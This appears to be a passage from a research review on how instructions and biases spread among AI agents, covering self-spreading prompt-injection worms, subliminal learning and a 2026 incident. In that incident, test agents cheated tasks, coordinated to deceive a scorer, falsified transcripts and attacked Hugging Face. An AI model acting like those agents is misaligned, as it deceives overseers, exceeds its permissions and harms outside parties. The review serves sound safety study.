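Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The search that had worked when agents met in pairs failed there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instruction. Only a hybrid, in which ordinary malicious software did part of the copying, had moderate success.

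The researchers examined about 700,000 posts made on the real Moltbook up to 18 March 2026, excluding a large spam campaign. They found roughly 2,000 posts, by about 400 accounts, that seemed to be attempts to start something self-spreading. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the activity. Some other agents followed the request, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did, and there was no sign that the request spread from them to further agents. One other campaign continued slightly longer after its main poster stopped, perhaps with help from people who had heard about it.

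The researchers used keywords to find candidates, so they could have missed subtle instructions. Their check makes a large, open outbreak on Moltbook unlikely, but can't rule out a small or disguised one.

### Success rates in AgentWorm

AgentWorm ran 2,250 trials across five models, using OpenClaw's real software on isolated test machines. A trial succeeded only if the instruction stayed in the agent's settings, made the agent perform an action after a restart, and appeared in what the agent later sent to others. The attacking agent could try up to three times.

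| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts | Passed the instruction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

As with the repeated attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, extra attempts helped less than they would have if the attempts were independent. With three independent attempts, each with a 22% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 53% of the time, but Kimi's measured rate was 40%.

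The numbers in the last column are higher than those in the second because an agent can refuse the action and still pass the instruction on. Counting only agents that visibly misbehave would miss some that spread the instruction.

The success rate also depended on how the attack reached the model. Direct messages succeeded 39% of the time against GLM-5, while add-ons from OpenClaw's marketplace succeeded 90% of the time. For Kimi, the figures were 31% and 53%. A model that rejects instructions in a message from an unknown sender may still follow the setup instructions of software it installs.

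Once an instruction was in an agent's settings, it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this, so these agents had a recovery rate of practically zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, deleted such an instruction from its own file.

AgentWorm also ran 90 chains of up to five hops, apparently with MiniMax-M2.5, its default and most susceptible model. Chains lasted an average of 4.8 hops through add-ons (96% success per hop), 4.1 through web pages (86%) and 3.0 through direct messages (74%). Add-ons and web pages delivered the same file every time, but agents reworded direct messages, making the instruction vaguer and less authoritative. This weakened the part that made agents comply, whereas in the paired meetings some beliefs lost their content without becoming less infectious.

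### What the projection assumes

AgentWorm assumes five contacts per agent and estimates 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 new infections per interaction cycle for Kimi and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax.

Its reproduction numbers of 21 to 32 are another measure of the same outbreaks. If every infected agent causes two new infections per cycle, the number of infected agents triples, which corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. The assumed 5% chance of recovery per cycle corresponds to a rate of −ln 0.95, or 0.051. Dividing the growth rate by the recovery rate gives 21, and the same calculation for MiniMax gives 32. These numbers are large mainly because, at that recovery rate, agents stay infected for an average of 20 cycles.

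The estimates also depend on the choice of success rate. Counting only first attempts lowers the number of new infections per cycle to 1.1 for Kimi and 3.1 for MiniMax. Using the rates at which agents passed the instruction on would raise the estimates, because an agent can spread the instruction without carrying out the harmful action.

A more serious problem is that each agent in the model meets five agents drawn at random from the whole population in every cycle, whereas real agents may keep talking to the same few. An agent with five fixed contacts can infect at most five others directly, so a figure of 21 would be impossible. With a 40% chance of infection and a 5% chance of clean-up in each cycle, it would have a 93% chance of infecting each contact before clean-up, and would infect about 4.7 agents on average. An agent infected by one of its own five contacts could infect at most the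 other four, and would infect 3.7 on average. That is still enough for an outbreak to grow, but with far less margin than the published ratio suggests.

The number of contacts probably varies between agents too. If 90 of 100 agents have two contacts and the other ten have 32, the average is five, as AgentWorm assumes. At a success rate of 40%, an outbreak that starts at an agent with two contacts causes an average of 0.8 new infections in its first cycle. But the ten agents with 32 contacts have 64% of all contacts, so the outbreak is likely to reach one of them soon, and each can cause up to 12.8 new infections per cycle. Early in an outbreak, agents infected through a contact cause an average of about 8.5 new infections per cycle, compared with 2.0 if every agent had five contacts.

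Assuming equal contacts therefore overstates the danger from most starting points and understates how fast an outbreak grows once it reaches a hub. The calculation assumes that busy agents are as easy to infect as quiet ones, which is doubtful given the dilution on the imitation Moltbook. AgentWorm doesn't measure how many contacts real OpenClaw agents have, so its projection is better read as a worked example than a forecast.

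AgentWorm gives two different estimates of how long MiniMax agents take to reach near-saturation, about five cycles in one place and seven to eight in another. If an outbreak starts with one agent and multiplies by 5.2 each cycle, it can reach at most about 3,800 of the assumed 40,000 agents in five cycles, so the longer estimate is more plausible.

### Inheriting unsafe work

Agents can also pass on unsafe behaviour without being instructed to copy anything. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a September 2026 study by Tencent's Zhuque Lab, examined what happens when one agent takes over another's unfinished work. It used 20 simulated tasks, such as releasing software, handling refunds and processing medical data.

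Each model received every task in three versions. One was a legitimate request, and another asked directly for a prohibited action. In the third, the agent inherited a history of work already heading towards that action and was asked only to continue. A protected log recorded whether the agent carried out the action.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
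| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Failure rates rose from 0–5% on normal work to 40–95% when agents were given another agent's bad plan, so a low rate on normal work is a poor guide to how an agent will handle such a plan. The comparison with direct requests is even more informative, because both versions had the same harmful goal. For DeepSeek, nine tasks that ended safely when requested directly ended in harm when the model inherited the work, and none changed in the other direction. For Qwen, the difference was one task out of 20, which could easily be chance.

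The study ran each version of each task only once, so zero failures in 20 normal runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals wrote all the unsafe histories, and real agents might produce different ones. Unlike the direct requests, the histories contained finished research, a plan and a proposed next action, and the study didn't test each of these separately.

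A run without harm didn't always mean that the model had resisted the instructions. When DeepSeek received only part of a history, it took no prohibited action in any of 60 runs, but it also never completed the task safely: 22 runs timed out and 38 ended without a resolution.

### Links that nobody planned

For unsafe work to spread, one agent's output also has to reach another agent. After OpenAI's agents gathered on shared message boards in 2026, the Tencent researchers looked for ways output could pass between test runs that were supposed to be separate. They examined 14 deployments of publicly available testing software and ran experiments on five mechanisms.

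By default, mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, put separate runs on the same local network. The researchers started a small server in one run and read three test messages from another. Disabling the second run's network access blocked the transfer. Harbor, another testing tool, gave each run its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, one attempt could overwrite another's files.

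The researchers supplied the network address themselves, and no model took part in the experiments. The audit therefore shows that text could travel between runs, but it does not show that agents would find the route or use it.

The study states that it did not demonstrate an autonomous outbreak over several hops. It tested the routes without agents, and tested agents on a single handoff with a history the researchers supplied. An experiment connecting the two would have to let agents find a route on their own, then trace what each one read, did and passed on.

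## Studies of bias passed through messages and training data

A bias, unlike a false claim or a self-copying instruction, is a shift across many outputs, each of which can look reasonable on its own. Suppose a slanted summary raises the share of the printer pipeline's recommendations that go to large suppliers from 50% to 60%. Over 100 runs, about ten recommendations change, but the text doesn't show which ones. An investigator would need nearly 400 runs with the slanted summary and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers therefore use measures that cover many answers at once, and their conclusions depend heavily on which measure they choose.

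### Agents that grow more certain

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) gave agents 70 scenarios, such as allocating a scarce kidney, each with three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent divided probability among the three candidates and gave a reason, which later agents read.

Their main measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for unequal incomes. Sort the k probabilities from smallest to largest, p<sub>(1)</sub> to p<sub>(k)</sub>. Then

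G = Σ<sub>l</sub> (2l − k − 1) p<sub>(l)</sub> / (k − 1)

With three options, this is the largest probability minus the smallest. It ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete certainty. If one agent answers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it scores 0.4, and if the next answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it scores 0.6. The paper's worked examples give 0.267 and 0.400 for these answers because they divide by k instead of k − 1. The relative Gini divides a later agent's average score by the first agent's, so it would be 1.5 here with either divisor.

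The relative Gini rose overall in chains of four agents for all eight models tested, even when the agents had different professions or functions. It also rose in parallel and fully connected designs, often most in the fully connected one. After four iterations of a fully connected design, the relative Gini was 2.04 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 for a mixture of the two. However, a Gini coefficient can't exceed 1, so a model whose first answers have an average Gini of 0.8 can't have a relative Gini above 1.25. DeepSeek-R1's small rise might mean only that its first answers already had a high Gini.

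The measure also doesn't show who benefits. Agents that favour the youngest candidate in half the scenarios and the oldest in the other half can score the same as agents that always favour the youngest. In one run, an agent gave a 50-year-old kidney patient a probability of 0.8 over patients aged 80 and 90, citing life expectancy, and the next agent raised it to 0.9. The score rose from 0.7 to 0.9, but whether that is bias is a question of medical ethics. A low score can also be misleading. In another run, the agents were asked which person to date, and the score fell almost to zero at the last agent because it gave an answer about insurance claims.

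Li and colleagues found that the final choices in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents favoured younger people, women and Black people. They counted only the last agent's choices, so this doesn't show whether the chain created the preference or the first agent already had it. The prompts also told agents to consider age, race and gender, which would be forbidden in most real pipelines.

The comparison of shapes is weaker than it looks because each agent in the serial design received the reasoning of every earlier agent, which made the design densely connected by this report's definition of an edge. The study also lacked a control in which a single agent reconsidered its own answer several times, so it is hard to separate the effect of other agents' messages from a tendency to grow more certain with each revision.

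In one visa scenario, Gemini agents divided their probability evenly among the applicants until the researchers added a sentence saying that young people often accomplish innovative things. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest applicant, and later agents treated its reasoning as confirmation. The researchers call the sentence neutral, but it gives agents a reason to prefer younger applicants.

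### What 70%, 80% and threefold count

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, counted the biased answers that agents gave to multiple-choice questions. Each question had two stereotyped answers and a correct answer of "unknown". Four agents answered separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own for up to four rounds. In some runs, the agents had to represent social groups.

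The summary of results gives three striking figures: up to 70% new bias, spread to over 80% of agents and more than threefold amplification. Each comes from a different measure:

- The emergence rate is the share of conversations in which a stereotyped answer first appears in a given round.
- The propagation rate is the share of agents that switch to a stereotyped answer someone has already given, out of those that could.
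- The amplification rate is the number of agents giving stereotyped answers in a given round, divided by the number at the start.

If one of four agents starts with a stereotyped answer and two of the other three switch to it in the next round, the propagation rate is 67% and the amplification rate is 3, although only two agents changed their answers. The conversation doesn't count towards the emergence rate in that round, because the bias was there from the start. An already biased agent that switches to the other stereotype also counts towards propagation.

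The three figures are also peaks from particular settings, so they don't describe a typical group. Amplification was more than threefold for Qwen-2.5-7B when agents competed. For GPT-4o-mini, it was more than twofold when agents cooperated or debated, while competition reduced it.

Another measure, robustness, is the share of conversations in which no agent's final answer is stereotyped. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini on one set of questions:

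| Groups the agents represent | Single agent | Cooperating | Debating | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups in the question | 86.4% | 84.3% | 77.6% | 26.7% |
| Other groups | 91.7% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 71.8% |
| None | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues take such declines as a sign that communication can amplify bias, but a group can score lower than a single agent even without communication, because it fails if any of its four agents gives a stereotyped answer. If each agent independently had the single agent's 86.4% chance of avoiding stereotypes, all four would avoid them only 55.7% of the time. Only the competing agents in the top row clearly did worse than that. Because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, a fair baseline would be higher than 55.7%, though still below 86.4%.

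The amplification rates avoid this problem by comparing each group with its own starting point, so they are better evidence that stereotypes spread between agents, mostly in the first round of discussion. The table is still useful for comparing roles. Agents that represented no group and cooperated did no worse than a single agent, but results were much worse when agents were told to speak for rival groups and compete.

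### Two results on density

Denser networks were less robust in this study. With five cooperating agents representing the groups in the question, robustness fell from 86.9% in a chain to 81.8% in a fully connected network for GPT-4o-mini, and from 83.9% to 70.7% for Llama 3.1 70B.

By contrast, *Corrupting Ties* (2026) found that dense connections limited the spread of bias when it was injected into one agent at a time. Bias injected into a central agent changed about 27% of decisions among the agents around it and 22% of the central agent's own later decisions, far more than bias injected at the edge of the network.

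The difference probably comes from where the bias starts. Extra links dilute a bias that only one agent has, as they did with the stubborn attacker that Abedini and colleagues tested, but if every agent has some tendency to stereotype, an extra link may just as easily bring another stereotype. A network also fails on robustness if even one agent is biased, which puts networks where every agent hears everything at a disadvantage.

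### When a group dampens its members' bias

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pipeline could weaken a bias they had put into its agents. The task was to predict which students would fail a course. The researchers secretly instructed one or more agents to favour women, or men, in borderline cases.

They measured the change against a run without the instruction:

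FBS = (b<sub>f</sub> − r<sub>f</sub>) + (r<sub>d</sub> − b<sub>d</sub>)

FBS stands for Favor Bias Strength. The predicted failure rate is b without the instruction and r with it, for the favoured group f and the disfavoured group d. If the instruction lowers the predicted failure rate for women from 30% to 24% and raises it for men from 34% to 37%, FBS is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. FBS measures only changes in these rates, so a system that already treated women and men unequally can still score zero.

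In the simpler pipeline, an Explanation agent described patterns in the data and a Prediction agent made the forecast. The second pipeline added a conventional statistical predictor, which was not given the secret instruction. If the two forecasts agreed on pass or fail, the system used the statistical one; otherwise, a Judge agent decided. When only the Prediction agent had the instruction to favour women, the second pipeline cut the average FBS across five models by 74%, from about 0.21 to 0.05.

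The protection weakened when the Explanation, Prediction and Judge agents all had the instruction. Wu and colleagues conclude that the combined bias then exceeds the sum of the separate biases, but their own figures for the instruction to favour women are mixed:

| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | Effect with all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
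| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

The combined effect is larger for two models, and only Gemini's difference is large compared with the reported uncertainty.

An effect like Gemini's is easy to explain, though, because a biased forecast changes the outcome only if it disagrees with the statistical predictor and the Judge sides with it. Suppose 5% of forecasts are normally in dispute and the Judge sides with the Prediction agent in 20% of disputes, so 1% of outcomes change. If bias in the Prediction agent raises disputes to 20%, 4% of outcomes change. The result is also 4% if only the Judge is biased and sides with the Prediction agent in 80% of disputes. With both biased, 16% of outcomes change, an increase of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 for either bias alone.

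A group therefore seems most likely to reduce a bias when something that doesn't share it can overrule the biased agent. Later agents can also weaken the bias by relying on their own views, as in the *ValueFlow* tests, but a reviewer with the same instruction as the biased agent offers little protection.

The effect of the instruction also depended on the data. In the maths course, where women passed more often, a single agent had an average FBS of 0.246 when told to favour women and 0.095 when told to favour men. In the Portuguese course, where men passed more often, the instruction to favour men had the larger effect. An instruction seems to have more effect when it matches a pattern already in the data the model is given.

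### A minority that never changes its view

In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) studied agents with fixed views in a much larger group. Fifty Llama 3.2 agents discussed four policies for ten rounds, and every agent read what all the others wrote. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Up to ten agents always answered +2. The rest started between −1 and +1 and could move by at most one point per round.

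The researchers compared the results with the Friedkin–Johnsen model of averaging, with the ordinary agents' stubbornness (their attachment to their starting views) set at 0.5. The table shows the ordinary agents' average shift after ten rounds. The third column comes from a separate calculation with their stubbornness set to zero.

| Biased agents | Published model, stubbornness 0.5 | Averaging, stubbornness 0 | AI safety | Climate change | Vaccine mandates | Immigration |
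|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.91 |

Llama 3.2 agents shifted their views much further than the published averaging model predicts. Berjawi and colleagues suggest that discussion in language amplifies a minority's influence beyond what numerical averaging can explain. But they chose the model's stubbornness value instead of estimating it, and averaging with no stubbornness gives shifts about as large as Llama's. The simplest explanation is that the agents gave little weight to their randomly assigned views.

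Even the published baseline is doubtful. With equal weights and a stubbornness of 0.5, the formula settles at about 0.34 for ten biased agents, not the published 0.47, and it gets most of the way there within three rounds instead of rising steadily.

Llama may still have moved faster than averaging predicts. It made most of its shift in the first three rounds, whereas with ten biased agents, averaging without stubbornness produces only a little over half of its ten-round shift by then.

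On three of the four topics, opinions moved by 0.66 to 0.78 in the direction the biased agents would have pushed them, even with no biased agents present. Opinions on climate change ended lower with two biased agents than with none. AI safety is the cleanest test because opinions there hardly moved without biased agents, yet ten biased agents shifted them by 1.49. An experiment with the biased minority at −2 would show how much of the effect on the other topics came from the model's own leanings.

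The researchers also compared the wording of the agents' explanations, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. As the number of biased agents grew, the other agents' explanations became more like theirs, even where stated opinions had moved only moderately. The difference between wording and opinion was clearest on AI safety, which had the greatest similarity in wording when there were many biased agents but the smallest shift in opinion.

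This is weaker evidence that wording spreads more readily than opinion. The two are measured on different scales, and two agents discussing the same policy will use similar language anyway. The published heatmap also gives a similarity score for groups with no biased agents, where the formula has nothing to compare. The researchers measured wording only in the final round, so they can't tell whether it changed before opinions did.

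### Bias with no visible content

In all these experiments, a reader could find arguments for the favoured side in the messages. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, instead studied a bias that starts from seemingly unrelated text. In subliminal prompting, unrelated words or numbers in a prompt make a model more likely to mention a particular concept.

*Thought Virus* reports that one agent prompted in this way passed the bias through six-agent networks with two different layouts. The bias weakened as it spread, but agents throughout the network still mentioned the concept more often than usual. This is evidence that such a bias can survive several handoffs, though six agents are too few to show how far it would spread in a large pipeline.

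Small cues can also add up within a single prompt. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found that the effects of irrelevant wording choices are roughly additive in log-odds. A cue that raises the log-odds of an answer by 0.5 turns a 50% chance into 62%, and ten such cues turn it into 99.3%. Qwen3-8B answered "no" to a moral question 94% of the time, but the researchers got it to answer "yes" almost always by choosing among faithful paraphrases of an unrelated story. Cues found on one model often pushed other models in the same direction. In ordinary text, cues would presumably point in different directions and mostly cancel out. The experiment also didn't pass cues between agents.

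### Learning from another model's outputs

Bias can spread through training as well as through the text that an agent reads, since developers often train models on what other models have written.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pass a preference to another through training data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number, then train a student model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says "cat", although its training data never mentioned animals.

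One explanation is that the teacher's preference determines the next digit at a few positions, and these small influences add up over thousands of examples. At most positions, teachers with different preferences would choose the same digit. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the few positions where teachers would differ were ignored during training.

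Removing suspicious words may not stop a trait from spreading, even through ordinary text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a trait could spread through faithful paraphrases, including paraphrases of text whose meaning opposed it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences spread in all eight new training tasks it tried, though not for every animal. When the training data consisted of summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost 100% of the time, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

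### Conditions and disputes

The most important known condition for subliminal learning is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues had shown reliable transfer only between such models. There is some evidence that traits also transfer between different base models through ordinary language, but the text in that work still contained associations with the trait.

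Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Most open-model experiments used LoRA, a form of training that uses less computation because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't transfer at all. Transfer disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

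The effect also depended on the standing instructions. At rank 32, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, 20% when the instructions called it ChatGPT, and 13% when it had none. A test without the instructions used in training could therefore miss most of the effect.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, dispute that the effect depends on LoRA. They gave the teacher a preference by directly altering its internal activity. When they then trained all the student's weights, the preference still passed on in all four models they tested. Telling the teacher what to prefer, as Cloud and colleagues had, worked in only one of the four. Morgulis and Hewitt also cite a later study that found transfer at every LoRA rank once the researcher adjusted the other training settings.

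Together, these results make it unlikely that subliminal learning is only a side effect of LoRA. But the most reliable version uses an artificially strong signal, so it provides little evidence about how often a teacher with an ordinary bias passes it on by accident.

### When the teacher only gives scores

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge model could pass a trait to a neutral student model that never saw the judge's writing. The judge only marked which of two answers it preferred, which is one bit of information per example.

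In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a small student model write lists of invented words or numbers. A judge with a favourite animal scored the lists, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair, the student's preference moved towards its judge's. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, which is strong evidence that this difference caused it.

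The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%. In several of the successful combinations, the student's choice of animal hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. However, they report that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers affected students' answers, which matters more for deployed systems than a preference for an animal.

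### Training as a slower edge

Training a model on another model's output works like an edge between agents, except that the output changes the trained model's weights instead of its context. A slant spreads slowly along this edge because developers train models far less often than agents exchange messages. Once in the weights, it returns in every session until someone retrains or replaces the model, whereas a slant in an agent's context can disappear when the software clears that context. In the spread equations, the recovery rate for a slant in the weights is zero between training runs.

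A trained bias can also reach several agents at once. If the Planner, both Workers and the Reviewer run on the same student model, they all acquire its bias when the developer installs it, without exchanging a message. The graph of the pipeline would show nothing unusual, and the Reviewer would have difficulty noticing a bias it shares.

A student model may later teach another model, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies traits passed down such lines of models. Repeated training can also remove information unintentionally. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rare cases in the original data, an effect they called model collapse.

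A simple calculation shows why. If you fit a bell curve to 100 measurements, then repeatedly draw 100 values from the latest curve and fit a new curve to them, the fitted variance shrinks by an average of 1% each time because a sample tends to miss the extremes. After 100 generations, an average of about 37% of the original variance remains. If 10 of the 100 values in each generation come from the original source, the variance settles above 90% of the original. Fresh data plays the same role here as correction does in a chain of agents. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved a more general version in 2024, showing that repeated training can stay stable if the first model is accurate enough and enough of the data is real.

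Real data helps preserve variety but doesn't necessarily remove a bias, since the original data may contain it too. Tracing a bias learned in training requires a different map from the one that shows messages. It would have to record which base model each model came from as well as whose output it learned from, because subliminal transfer is most reliable between models with the same starting weights. Two agents from different companies might look independent but share a bias if both companies had adapted the same public model.

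## Observations and incident reports from deployed agents

People studying agents outside the laboratory usually have to use the text the agents left behind to work out which one received the seed, whereas an experimenter already knows. Three episodes from 2026 left a lot of text: a public social network for agents, a message board that agents set up inside OpenAI's systems, and an old German wiki that other OpenAI agents took over. The two OpenAI episodes happened during internal training or testing, but the agents in both reached other people's computers.

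### Moltbook in its first nine days

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. People can post on it only through an agent. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public archive covering 28 January to 5 February, when 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments.

Conversations started quickly but were short. Half of all first comments arrived within 16 seconds, but 88.8% of comments answered the original post, and only about 300 answered a reply to another comment. At least half of the agents never replied to anyone. The average agent replied to more than five others, so those that did reply must have averaged about eleven or more. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents had replied to each other.

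Claims could still circulate through longer loops, although having few two-way pairs means that few claims bounce between two agents. If 100 agents are arranged in a circle and each reads the next ten, no two agents read each other, yet the spectral radius is 10. The reply network also misses many edges, because it doesn't record agents that read a post without replying.

Humans were behind some of the activity. Posting followed a daily rhythm that peaked in American and European business hours. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of coordination, such as numbered names and duplicate posts, among 3,734 agents (13.7%), which suggests that single owners ran groups of them. The largest operation posted the same text about a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 names. The text may never have passed from one agent to another, although counting copies would suggest that it had spread to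 136 agents.

Injection attempts are hard to count. Software that searched for suspicious patterns flagged 15,915 attacks among the 483,065 posts and comments, and classed 3.7% of those attacks, about 590, as prompt injection. A separate scan in the same study found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. The two counts differ almost ninefold, so the total depends heavily on the search patterns. The study's example of prompt injection is a post about a flaw in the site's voting system, which isn't an instruction hidden in data.

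Adoption is even harder to measure. Of the responses to attack posts, 4.9% complied, 7.5% gave a warning or reported the post, and 17.0% discussed it as philosophy. A reply that agrees with a post doesn't show that the agent changed its settings or gave away a password. One post provides a cleaner test because it contained a hidden instruction for any agent that read it to reply with a particular word, so the reply itself would be adoption. But an agent that didn't reply may have resisted the instruction or never seen the post, so even this test gives only a minimum number of adopters and can't give the probability of adoption.

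Vote scores don't reliably measure how many agents read a post or agreed with it. The top post had 730,718 points, almost 27 for every agent in the archive, so its score can't be a count of agents that agreed with it. Attack posts averaged 309 points, six times as many as normal posts, but four posts with a combined 2.77 million points probably account for more than half of the attack posts' total. Attack posts also received about twice as many comments as normal posts, which is better evidence that more agents read them. The search by Papadopoulos and colleagues is more informative about onward spread, and they found little of it.

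### The July message board

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant each agent to work alone. But they all downloaded software from the same internal repository, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

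These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

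Many agents found the board because they were stuck. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and agents with such tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours, 76 had. The second three hours added fewer than half as many agents as the first, though they would have added far more if each agent had kept recruiting others at a constant rate. The numbers rose again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Growth seems to have depended largely on how many agents were running and searching the repository. The simplified spread equation doesn't account for this limit because it assumes that nearly every agent is still available to adopt the seed.

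The attack spread faster. On 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent reproduced the method and posted it. Participation in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period.

The 90% figure is a poor estimate of the adoption probability β. These agents weren't typical, since they were already using a board mostly devoted to cheating, and each could read many messages about the attack before joining. They also had their own reasons for joining. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol classified these reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results closely.

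### A false belief that nobody could test

Most of this activity stemmed from a mistaken belief. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, an idea they had taken from the paper describing ExploitGym. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the answers would have passed.

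The agent that started the board passed this belief to a successor working on the same task. The successor then organised hundreds of agents to deceive a check that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

The agents dropped other false claims quickly. When their working environments began to reset unexpectedly, one agent blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported resets without any shortage, and the explanation lost support. Another agent predicted when the next resets would come, and agents on the board dropped its theory when the prediction failed. The belief about the scorer was much harder to disprove, because an agent normally stopped running once it submitted an answer and couldn't tell the others its score. In these few cases at least, whether agents dropped a claim depended on whether evidence against it could reach the board.

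Agents also developed ways to make a transcript show a false command or result, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such entries. All the examples investigators found were small, obvious tests, though subtle falsifications would be harder to spot. At least three agents seem to have done this before the agent whose method spread. One of them stopped running 22 seconds later, probably because it had broken its own environment. The other two apparently hadn't posted ready-to-use code with instructions, which may explain why no other agents copied them.

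Names were unreliable too, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Coordinators and refusals

The successor agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Hub theory would predict this drop, but many ordinary agents stopped too, and the attack had produced little that helped with scoring. The episode therefore doesn't show what would have happened if only the coordinators had stopped.

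Few agents refused to take part. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another carried on but avoided actions that could disrupt Hugging Face's computers. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The board could therefore spread restraint as well as encouragement, but examples of restraint are rare. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

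### How much the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. It also limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest (Wijk et al.). In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger points out that such groups depend on the company for access and have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

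The final set of transcripts covered the board well. The first set, of about 285, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for contact with the board. The investigators then tried to find who wrote 100 randomly chosen messages, and traced 93 to the exact action and another six to a likely author. Their findings don't cover the boards that agents had used during training since May, which OpenAI excluded from the investigation.

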